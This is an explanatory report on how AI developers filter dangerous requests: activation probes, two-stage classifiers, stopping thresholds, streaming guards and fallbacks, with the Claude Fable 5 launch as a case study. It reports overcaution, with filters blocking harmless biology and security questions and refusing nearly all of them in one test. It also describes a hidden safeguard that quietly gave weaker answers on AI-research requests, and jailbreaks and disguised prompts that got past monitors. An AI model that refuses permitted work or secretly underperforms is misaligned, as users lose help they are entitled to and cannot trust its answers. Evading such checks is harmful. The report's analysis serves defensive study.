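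BCE is again the penalty for a wrong probability, and y is the label. The weights w_t add up to 1, and higher scores get larger weights. The number τ controls how unequal the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. If an exchange had only three positions, with scores of −5, 0 and 3, their weights would be 0.03%, 4.7% and 95.2%.

This helps when, for example, two answers open with the same harmless paragraph on how a virus got its name, but one continues with more history and the other with dangerous instructions. Ordinary training labels the shared paragraph harmless in the first answer and harmful in the second, so the probe learns to score it at 50%. With the new weights, the probe can score the paragraph low with almost no penalty, because low scores barely count. It only has to score high once the instructions begin, so it has less need to predict what comes next than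 Anthropic's 2025 output classifier did.

In the harmless answer, the same weights lead to a large penalty for a false alarm, because any high score receives most of the weight. This suits a filter on a live stream, where one flag can end the answer.

In tests, smoothing and weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more.

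### The running average in deployment

In deployment, the system would have to store the last 16 scores of every conversation to compute the same average. Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average instead, which needs only one stored number. With a decay of 0.9, a value chosen here for illustration, the rule is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest score

Suppose the average is −5 and the next token scores +10. The new average is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −3.5, still clearly on the harmless side. If the scores then return to −5, the average falls back toward −5.

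If the scores change from −5 to +5 and stay there, the average rises to −4.0 at the first token and passes zero at the seventh, where it reaches 0.2. The spike was twice as high as the new level but lasted only one token. Seven tokens are about half a sentence, so the delay is small.

A lower decay reacts faster and forgives less. At 0.5, the same spike of +10 would carry the average straight to +2.5.

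### Probes and classifiers together

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. None of these attackers' work had appeared in the classifiers' training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It outperformed the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and almost matched the larger one, with all three set to refuse the same share of ordinary chats. It flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is tolerable in a first stage but would be a serious drawback in a standalone filter.

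Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second classifier to catch what the first missed.

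One plausible reason is that the assistant has to decode a disguised request to answer it usefully. Its activations may therefore contain the decoded meaning even when a separate classifier fails to decode the request. Kramár and colleagues cite a study that fits this explanation, in which probes were a stronger defense than language models against requests written in cipher.

The test has weaknesses. It used a fixed set of attacks, so nobody could adjust them after seeing how the probe responded. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best mix of probe and classifier on the same data they used to report the result, although a plain average did nearly as well. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, far fewer than some current assistants accept.

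### Anthropic's production system of January 2026

The final system puts these parts together. The probe monitors every exchange while the assistant is writing. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −6. The final score is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5. The classifier outweighs the probe only because it was more confident. If it had given −4, the final score would have been +0.4.

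Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from this trial.

| | Traffic reaching a second stage | Relative compute | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
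|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | No second stage | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The total fell from 27.8 to 3.5 mostly because the probe reduced the first stage's contribution, previously 77% of the total, to almost nothing. The larger classifier's contribution also fell by nearly half because fewer exchanges reached it.

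If the older system in the table added close to the 23.7% extra computing that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one adds less than 1%. With so small an increase, a developer has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

The evidence on security is good but weaker than the table might suggest. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But at the failure rate of the old separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced only 3.7 failures on average. If failures occur at random, a system with that same rate would have one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the first two-stage system, the expected number is 1.7, which is hardly distinguishable from one. The results are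 consistent with a system that is about as strong as its predecessors and uses a small fraction of the compute, but they don't establish that it is stronger.

The participants also came from the same kind of bounty program as before. The first two-stage system had done well in that program, but outside experts later defeated it.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's first stage sorts content by topic, as in its scan of Astra conversations. OpenAI described an earlier, biology-only version in its July 2025 safety document for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could browse the web and operate software. That version used a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. It ran on all of the agent's traffic and scanned the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

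Anthropic's first stage, by contrast, checks for signs of an attack. Sorting by topic sends every biology question to the more compute-intensive second stage, including the nursing student's question about snake venom, so it saves less compute when many users are biologists. But a topic classifier only has to recognize that a text concerns biology, which is easier than judging whether the person asking intends harm. The second-stage model, which can reason about intent, makes that harder judgment.

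| | Share detected | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% of biology content | 73.7% | Prompts and answers resembling everyday traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% of content it should block | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult biology cases |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flagged wasn't biology, but these false positives use some extra computing and do little other harm. False positives from the reasoning monitor are more serious because they block answers. More than a third of its flags in this test were wrong, and OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

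The 83.8%, which looks low for a last line of defense, comes from an unusually hard test. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that biology experts had to label by hand. The monitor's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher. Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% would not give the detection rate of the whole system, because the two tests used different material.

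Sixteen experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also tested the complete system. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem in each case or concluded on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three weaknesses, each of which let users get past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure.

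OpenAI kept the design for later models. It treated GPT-5 as equally risky in biology, and Cunningham and colleagues quote GPT-5's safety document on the same topical first tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) extends the two-tier design to cybersecurity, with a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard as the second tier. Its section on this monitor gives no detection rates. The card's cybersecurity scores, 97.8% on real conversations and 98.7% on artificial ones, measure how often the model behaved safely, not how well the monitor worked.

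The same caution applies to Astra's jailbreak scores, which come from tests with the filters off. OpenAI says that its production classifiers make jailbreaking "much more difficult," but those scores don't measure how much. OpenAI now uses both approaches, sorting by topic and running small classifiers that read Astra's activations.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble defensive security work, which resembles ordinary programming. The probes read only the prompt and use a single layer from the middle of the model.

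The main problem they found was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and a harmful request can be a few lines among all that code. Suppose 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score +10 each, and the rest score −5. The average is −4.998, almost the same as the −5 for a harmless prompt. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks.

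Training on long prompts solves this, but it took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They chose one that splits the prompt into overlapping windows of ten tokens, computes a weighted average in each window, and uses the highest result. Its first step is a small neural network instead of a plain weighted sum. The window size is close to the 16 tokens that worked best at Anthropic, though the two groups studied different dangers.

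They also tried an exponential moving average, taking its highest value anywhere in the prompt.

| | Linear probe, average of whole prompt | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks missed in conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
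| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks missed after an AI had disguised them | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The moving average caught most attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's probe may not have the same fault, because Kramár and colleagues did not use Anthropic's weighted loss, and they used a decay of 0.5, at which a single spike can push the average over the threshold. A spike is also more likely in a prompt of a million tokens. Even this probe might work on long prompts as the first stage of a two-stage system, since the second stage could clear the 13.6% of harmless long prompts that the probe flags.

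The selected probe is a better compromise. To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues combined all the errors into one weighted figure, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as missed attacks. The selected probe scored 2.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, where lower is better. For Flash and Pro, these figures don't support the paper's claim, made in one place, that its probes outperform language models. The margins of error are wide, so "comparable" is a fairer description. That is still impressive, because the probe costs over 10,000 times less to run.

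Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests code. It tried about 2,500 probes, and the best had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

### Sending only the uncertain cases

Google's two-stage system differs from Anthropic's in how it treats high scores. It accepts the probe's classification if the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends everything in between to Gemini. A very high score is therefore enough to flag a prompt, whereas in Anthropic's system a high score triggers the larger classifier. Google's version saves a little computing on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when a very high or very low score is wrong.

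When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination of probe and Flash made fewer errors than either alone. A cheaper setting, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, also did better than Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. Pairing the probe with the larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of spending. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the savings are much better established than the gains in accuracy.

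Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The last row of the table comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests, about twice as many as Flash. Google still runs probes against cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, and this research informed their design.

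## When a response is stopped: thresholds and checking during generation

Every design described so far produces a score, and the developer must choose the threshold at which to stop a response. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful responses but also more harmless ones. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing the threshold, which is a useful standard for judging developers' choices.

### Weighing a wrongful stop against a miss

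Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, c_FP the cost of stopping a harmless response and c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Stopping is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the response through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

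p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a wrongful stop are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A system with that threshold will stop some responses even though 998 out of 1,000 like them are harmless, because 998 wrongful stops do 998 units of harm, while the two misses would do 2,000.

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the exchanges rated at 2% are harmful. A raw score usually isn't calibrated, partly because developers train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real exchange in 10,000 is. At a score of 0.91, the odds of harm are about 10 to 1 in the training data but about 1 to 1,000 in real traffic. A developer who stops responses at 0.91 may therefore be applying the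 0.1% threshold without knowing it.

Calibration this fine is hard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images whose scores its developers call calibrated. On text, its average confidence was 89.5%, but only 84.7% of its verdicts were correct. A gap of five points matters little near a threshold of 50%, but a threshold of 0.1% requires telling 0.05% from 0.5%. Attackers make calibration harder by searching for wordings that the classifier scores too low.

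The rule also requires measuring the harm from a miss and the harm from a wrongful stop on one scale, and nobody has a good way to weigh a small contribution to a poisoning against ten minutes of a student's time. The harm from a miss should include only what the answer adds, which is small when any library has the same information. The harm from a wrongful stop depends on what the user gets instead. If a weaker model answers the question, the user loses less, and the threshold should be lower.

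### A toxicology student and a novelist

Suppose a system treats letting a harmful answer through as 1,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, so it stops an answer when the chance that the user means harm is above about 0.1%. A toxicology student asks why the antidote to a paracetamol overdose works best when doctors give it early. Perhaps one in 5,000 people who ask this means harm, or 0.02%, so the answer goes through. The student then asks which poisons a routine hospital test would miss. If one in 200 people who ask this means harm, or 0.5%, the system stops the answer, although the other 199 are students, nurses and readers of crime fiction. Nobody can estimate the ratio to within a factor of ten, and at a ratio of 100 the threshold would be about 1% and both answers would go through.

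The novelist wants a scene in which a pharmacist murders her business partner. Judged by the prompt alone, the request might have a 0.3% chance of leading to something harmful, which is over the threshold. But the finished scene may contain no usable method, and the chance would then drop to perhaps 0.01%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a real example of how much the response matters. A small model was asked for a staged accident, supposedly for a thriller, and described a mechanism and a cover-up. After safety training, the same model answered the same prompt with advice on the character's motives. If a scene does contain a working method, that method is as useful as it would be outside fiction.

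### Flagging a fixed share of ordinary traffic

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues instead ran their classifiers on WildChat and chose the threshold that flagged 0.1% of it. In a set of 100,000 chats, that threshold would flag the 100 with the highest scores. Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had earlier tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on refusals. The system's rate of wrongful refusals could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing excessive refusals. The system could also refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn queries.

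This is practical because a developer can measure a flag rate directly, whereas calibrating a probability near 0.1% would take many thousands of labelled real exchanges.

But every threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a wrongful stop, even if nobody has worked out the ratio. Suppose reviewers examined the exchanges that score just above the threshold and found that one in 50 was harmful. By stopping them, the developer accepts 49 wrongful stops to prevent one miss, which treats a miss as about 49 times as bad. That ratio seems far too low for help with a biological weapon and far too high for a rude joke. A developer that set both filters to flag 0.1% of exchanges would never see this mismatch.

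Keeping the flag rate fixed can also move the threshold in the wrong direction. If attacks become more common and the developer keeps the filter flagging 0.1% of live traffic, the threshold rises just as more of the flagged exchanges are harmful.

The overall false-positive rate doesn't show which users are affected. If chemistry makes up 0.5% of conversations and all the false positives occur there, an overall rate of 0.1% means that the filter wrongly stops one chemistry conversation in five. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

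A refusal rate measured on WildChat also doesn't carry over exactly to a company's own users. Anthropic set the thresholds for its separate classifiers and its exchange classifier to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but in production the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

### Before, during or after the writing

A check on the prompt need not add much delay, since the assistant can start writing while the check runs. But it can't judge the novelist's scene, which hasn't been written yet. A developer who wants to check the response itself has to decide what the user sees until that check finishes. As Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predict, Don't React*, a product can hold the text back, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and risk exposing the user to harmful text.

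Some systems, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, check tokens in batches. If such a system shows text immediately, the user can see up to one batch of harmful text plus whatever the assistant writes during the check. For example, with invented figures of 32 tokens per batch, 50 tokens per second and 100 milliseconds per check, the user could see up to 32 + 5 = 37 tokens, or about two sentences.

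How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. An attacker can do little with two sentences of a long laboratory procedure, but that much text can contain somebody's home address or an entire threat.

Partial exposure also changes the stopping threshold, because the system can wait for more evidence. Suppose again that a complete miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, that the next batch would carry a twentieth of the harm, and that reading it would settle whether the response is harmful. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × 50, while stopping now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1. Waiting is better when p is below 1/51, or about 2%, which is about twenty times the original threshold. Real evidence is rarely this conclusive, so the true threshold would be lower.

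If the system holds the text back, the only drawback of waiting is delay. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which a classifier checks each sentence while the assistant writes the next one, and the user sees a sentence only after the classifier has cleared it. They estimated the delay by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check.

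| | Time added to the complete response | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end, text held back | 36 ms, but the user sees nothing until then | None, if the check catches it |
| Writing pauses for a check after each piece | 576 ms | Any earlier piece that the classifier wrongly cleared |
| Each check runs while the assistant writes the next piece | 36 ms | The same |

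At 40 tokens per second, a 160-token response takes four seconds to write, and the user sees nothing during that time if the text is held back until the end. With overlapping checks, the first piece appears after about 0.3 seconds. The overlap works as long as each check takes less time than writing the next piece. At 320 tokens per second, the check takes longer, and the added time rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures are simulated, and a busy service would also have queues and network delays.

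Checks on individual tokens can be faster still. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several guards, which is less time than an assistant with 8 billion parameters needed to write one token.

Even a filter for fixed text patterns has to check each piece of a stream before releasing it, because it can't take back text it has already released. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) deals with patterns split across pieces, such as a card number that begins in one piece and ends in the next. The method is exact for such patterns, but it can't handle paraphrase or context.

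Text that the user hasn't seen can also be rewritten. In one test, the Qwen Team held back 40 tokens at a time and, when its classifier flagged them, had the assistant go back and try again up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of responses that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users would have waited for an extra 70 tokens on average.

### Classifiers built for streaming

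Most guard models are designed to classify a complete text. To check a response during generation, such a model has to reread it from the start each time, unless the system stores the earlier computation. If a 320-token response is checked every 32 tokens, the model reads 1,760 tokens in total. Qwen3Guard's streaming version reads and labels each token only once.

To train it, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each harmful response became harmful. The team cut the response off after each token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model also judged the unfinished text itself unsafe, the team marked that token as the boundary and labelled everything after it harmful. The second condition matters because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening.

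Across its tests, the Qwen Team reports that streaming lowers F1, an accuracy measure that combines precision and detection, by about two points. The loss is uneven, and on prompts in many languages the smallest model's score fell from 74.8 to 64.4.

The team also tested how promptly the classifier flags harm, using 813 responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence. When the text included the assistant's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the classifier detected harmful content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases.

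Kavumba and colleagues, who built a competing classifier, repeated the timing test with the largest streaming model in strict mode. The model flagged 89.9% of the responses by the end of the sentence marked as harmful and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. It also wrongly flagged 4.6% of a set of harmless responses that share many words with harmful ones. These results are decent, but the harmful sentence came first in 91% of the test responses, so the test is weak evidence about responses that start harmlessly and become harmful later.

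StreamGuard is a classifier that predicts how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. Four models each wrote four continuations for every training example, and the average harm score of those continuations was the training target. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of harmful responses on time, missed 4.9%, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless ones. Training on the worst continuation instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1% and the false positive rate to 6.8%.

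### How false alarms add up

A response that passes 99 checks and fails the hundredth still stops. Suppose each check has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless response. If 100 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%

With 1,000 checks, it would be about 9.5%.

Real checks are far from independent, because each one covers the same prompt and nearly all the same text as the one before. Suppose 10,000 harmless responses are each checked 100 times, and 100 of the million checks raise a false alarm. If the false alarms are scattered at random, they affect almost 100 responses, or 1%. If they come in runs of 20, because a response that looks suspicious at one token still looks suspicious at the next, they affect only five, or 0.05%.

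Yu and colleagues measured the total directly by counting a harmless response as a false positive if any check flagged it. *NExT-Guard* (2026), another study of streaming classifiers, also treats a response as flagged if it is flagged at any point. The averages below give equal weight to Yu and colleagues' five test sets.

| | Harmful responses caught within two sentences | Harmless responses flagged at any point |
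|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-text version | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |

The full-text version of Qwen3Guard raised twice as many false alarms as the streaming version. On the test set that includes the assistant's reasoning, it flagged 45.4% of harmless responses at some point, even though its F1 score on the complete responses was 95.3. Most of those false alarms probably came from judging unfinished text, which this version was never trained to do.

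Yu and colleagues built both SentGuard and one of the five test sets, so SentGuard's lead may be smaller on other test sets. Any early flag on a response that ends up harmful also raises the score in the first column, even if the harm starts only in the fifth sentence. The test sets contain many provocative prompts, so the false-positive rates would be much lower on everyday traffic.

Developers can limit the build-up of false alarms in several ways. Anthropic's probe uses a running average of scores. Qwen3Guard's streaming version requires two flagged tokens in a row, which would eliminate almost all false alarms if false flags were independent of one another. But if half of all false flags are followed by another, the rule removes only about half of them.

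Sharma and colleagues addressed the problem in training. Because a stop is final, they replaced the classifier's score at each token with the highest score so far. If a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the classifier is trained as if it had scored 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the spike adds to the training penalty at every later token. They made this change gradually because training on the maximum from the start can be unstable.

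A developer can also set the threshold using whole conversations, as Anthropic did with WildChat. The 0.1% then includes the effect of repeated checks, at least for conversations of similar length.

Running several classifiers at once also adds false alarms. If five filters each wrongly stop 0.1% of harmless responses, together they stop between 0.1% (if they all flag the same responses) and 0.5% (if they never overlap). Filters for different dangers tend to flag different harmless texts, so the total is probably near the upper end. Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these false alarms by averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier. Letting either one stop a response alone would produce more wrongful stops because their scores have a low correlation.

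At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, an agent would be stopped in about 5% of tasks that take 100 exchanges, if stops were independent. In practice, stops would cluster by subject, so an agent testing a company's network security might be stopped several times in an afternoon and one planning a holiday not at all.

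## What the user gets instead: refusal, a weaker model or vetted access

Offering a blocked user a useful alternative reduces the harm of a mistaken block, but it also makes blocking attackers less effective if the alternative helps them. Developers have several options, which balance these effects differently.

| What follows a flag | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user keeps |
|---|---|---|
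| Refusal message | The whole answer, often without learning what caused the refusal | No part of the answer, but the knowledge that the wording failed |
| Answer cut off midway | The rest of the answer | Whatever appeared before the stop |
| Safe partial answer | The details | General information, which can add up over many questions |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | Anything the weaker model is able and willing to give |
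| Limits on the account | The assistant's help with unrelated work too | The option of opening another account |
| Vetted access | Time spent applying, or all access for those who don't qualify | Everything the program unlocks, if they pass the vetting or steal a member's login |

Cutting off a response can do more harm when the assistant is an agent. If a filter stops an agent that has changed half the files in a software project, the project may no longer run, and the user has to work out which changes to keep.

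Safe partial answers come from the assistant model, not the filter. OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models to either answer or refuse, while the new method rewards the most useful answer that the rules permit. A novelist who asks for a poisoning scene involving a pharmacist could get one that describes her nerves and her alibi but leaves the method vague, which probably suits most novels. The risk is that someone could ask many such questions and piece together information that the model would have withheld from any single answer.

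The threshold of about 0.1%, for a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, assumed that a stopped user gets nothing. If the user instead gets a weaker model's answer that is worth 80% as much to them, a wrongful stop does only a fifth of the damage, and the threshold drops to about 0.02%. A good fallback model can therefore justify a much broader filter, but it must also be worse at the dangerous task, or the stop achieves nothing.

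### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic tried a very broad filter with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company restricted to vetted organizations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the public version classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead.

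In June the company said that the weaker model would answer "most requests" about biology and chemistry, and in biology that meant almost all of them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

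Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's research system refused, because a session can contain many requests. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software exploits. Working biologists could hardly use the new model, Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

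According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the effect of a flag also depended on how people reached the model. The web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus automatically and showed a notice naming the model. Software that used Anthropic's main developer interface got a refusal by default, with a reason and a category. Developers could turn on automatic fallback or write their own. If they did neither, their product might fail on some requests.

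### The hidden safeguard

A fourth safeguard covered requests for help in developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests instead of passing them to another model, but it answered less well, without notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, and adjusting the model with a light form of extra training.

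Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company worried about speeding up rivals who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe that risk was.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected fierce reactions, some from people who usually agree with the company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the limits strengthened the case that AI safety was hype meant to justify monopolistic behavior. In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert accepted the visible filters as frustrating but within the company's rights, and asked why requests about AI research didn't get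 the same treatment.

Within two days, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff," and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. Lambert credited the company for the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust.

Secrecy has one advantage, since an attacker who doesn't know that a filter has reacted has no reason to try another wording. But it makes every false positive worse. A student whose question wrongly triggers a visible fallback can rephrase it, use another product or complain. If the fallback is hidden, she may base a month of work on a deliberately weakened answer, and the developer never hears about the mistake. Researchers testing the model would also be measuring weakened answers without knowing it. These harms seem far too great to accept for a risk whose severity Anthropic itself was unsure of.

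### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the visible filters were so broad. Anthropic classes cybersecurity requests as benign, ambiguous or harmful. A search for security flaws is ambiguous, because defenders and attackers both need it, while a request to chain several exploits together is harmful. The classifier blocks ambiguous and harmful requests, and also blocks some that are probably benign as a safety margin. Anthropic made that margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

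The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that look almost harmless, as well as those whose scores a jailbreak has lowered. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores harmful requests at 0.9, ambiguous ones at 0.6 and routine debugging at 0.1, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.3. A jailbroken ambiguous request would then score 0.3 and get past a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 would stop it, but would also stop any debugging question that happened to score 0.25. If a jailbreak lowered scores by 0.8, even the harmful request would score only 0.1 and get past both thresholds.

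This reasoning was soon tested when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to both models on June 12. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

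Anthropic says the jailbreak unlocked only borderline behavior. Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

That block seems to prevent very little, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. The block may still make commercial sense. A developer that can lose its best product for almost three weeks over a miss it considers harmless has a strong reason to accept many wrongful blocks, and threat assessments don't count those.

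### What the reported improvements measure

On August 7 Anthropic announced the rewritten biology rules and the 85% cut in biology fallbacks. The change reduced total fallbacks by 67% on Claude.ai, the chat service, but by only 7% on the developer platform.

If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both platforms, these figures imply that biology had caused about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai (0.67 / 0.85) and about 8% on the developer platform (0.07 / 0.85). The update helped people who ask about lab results and symptoms, but programmers mostly ran into other filters and would hardly have noticed it.

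The announcement doesn't include a miss rate from before or after the change. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for requests it was right to stop. An 85% cut would leave 150 fallbacks. The same cut could preserve all 100 correct stops or only 60, in which case 40 dangerous requests would now get through.

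The company has published more about what the filter misses in cybersecurity. An outside partner testing Fable 5 at launch found that the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. These results come from the launch version of the filter and don't measure the share of harmful requests that gets through in real traffic.

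On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a narrower cybersecurity filter. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, claims 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to help anyone find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some requests that the old filter stopped as intended are therefore no longer blocked. The announcement also gives the figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but this is a different measure because interventions include correct stops. The comparison is with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, so some of the improvement may undo the extra false alarms that the July classifier added.

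The change is more than a reversal, however. In its safety document for the new model, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but acknowledges that the filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* attributes the changes to customer complaints and quotes no independent measurement of either percentage. Anthropic has since released another version, described in its *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the September figures no longer describe its newest model.

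### Distorted benchmarks

Fallbacks also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. A tester who sent it a science question might get an answer from Opus 4.8, or no answer. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

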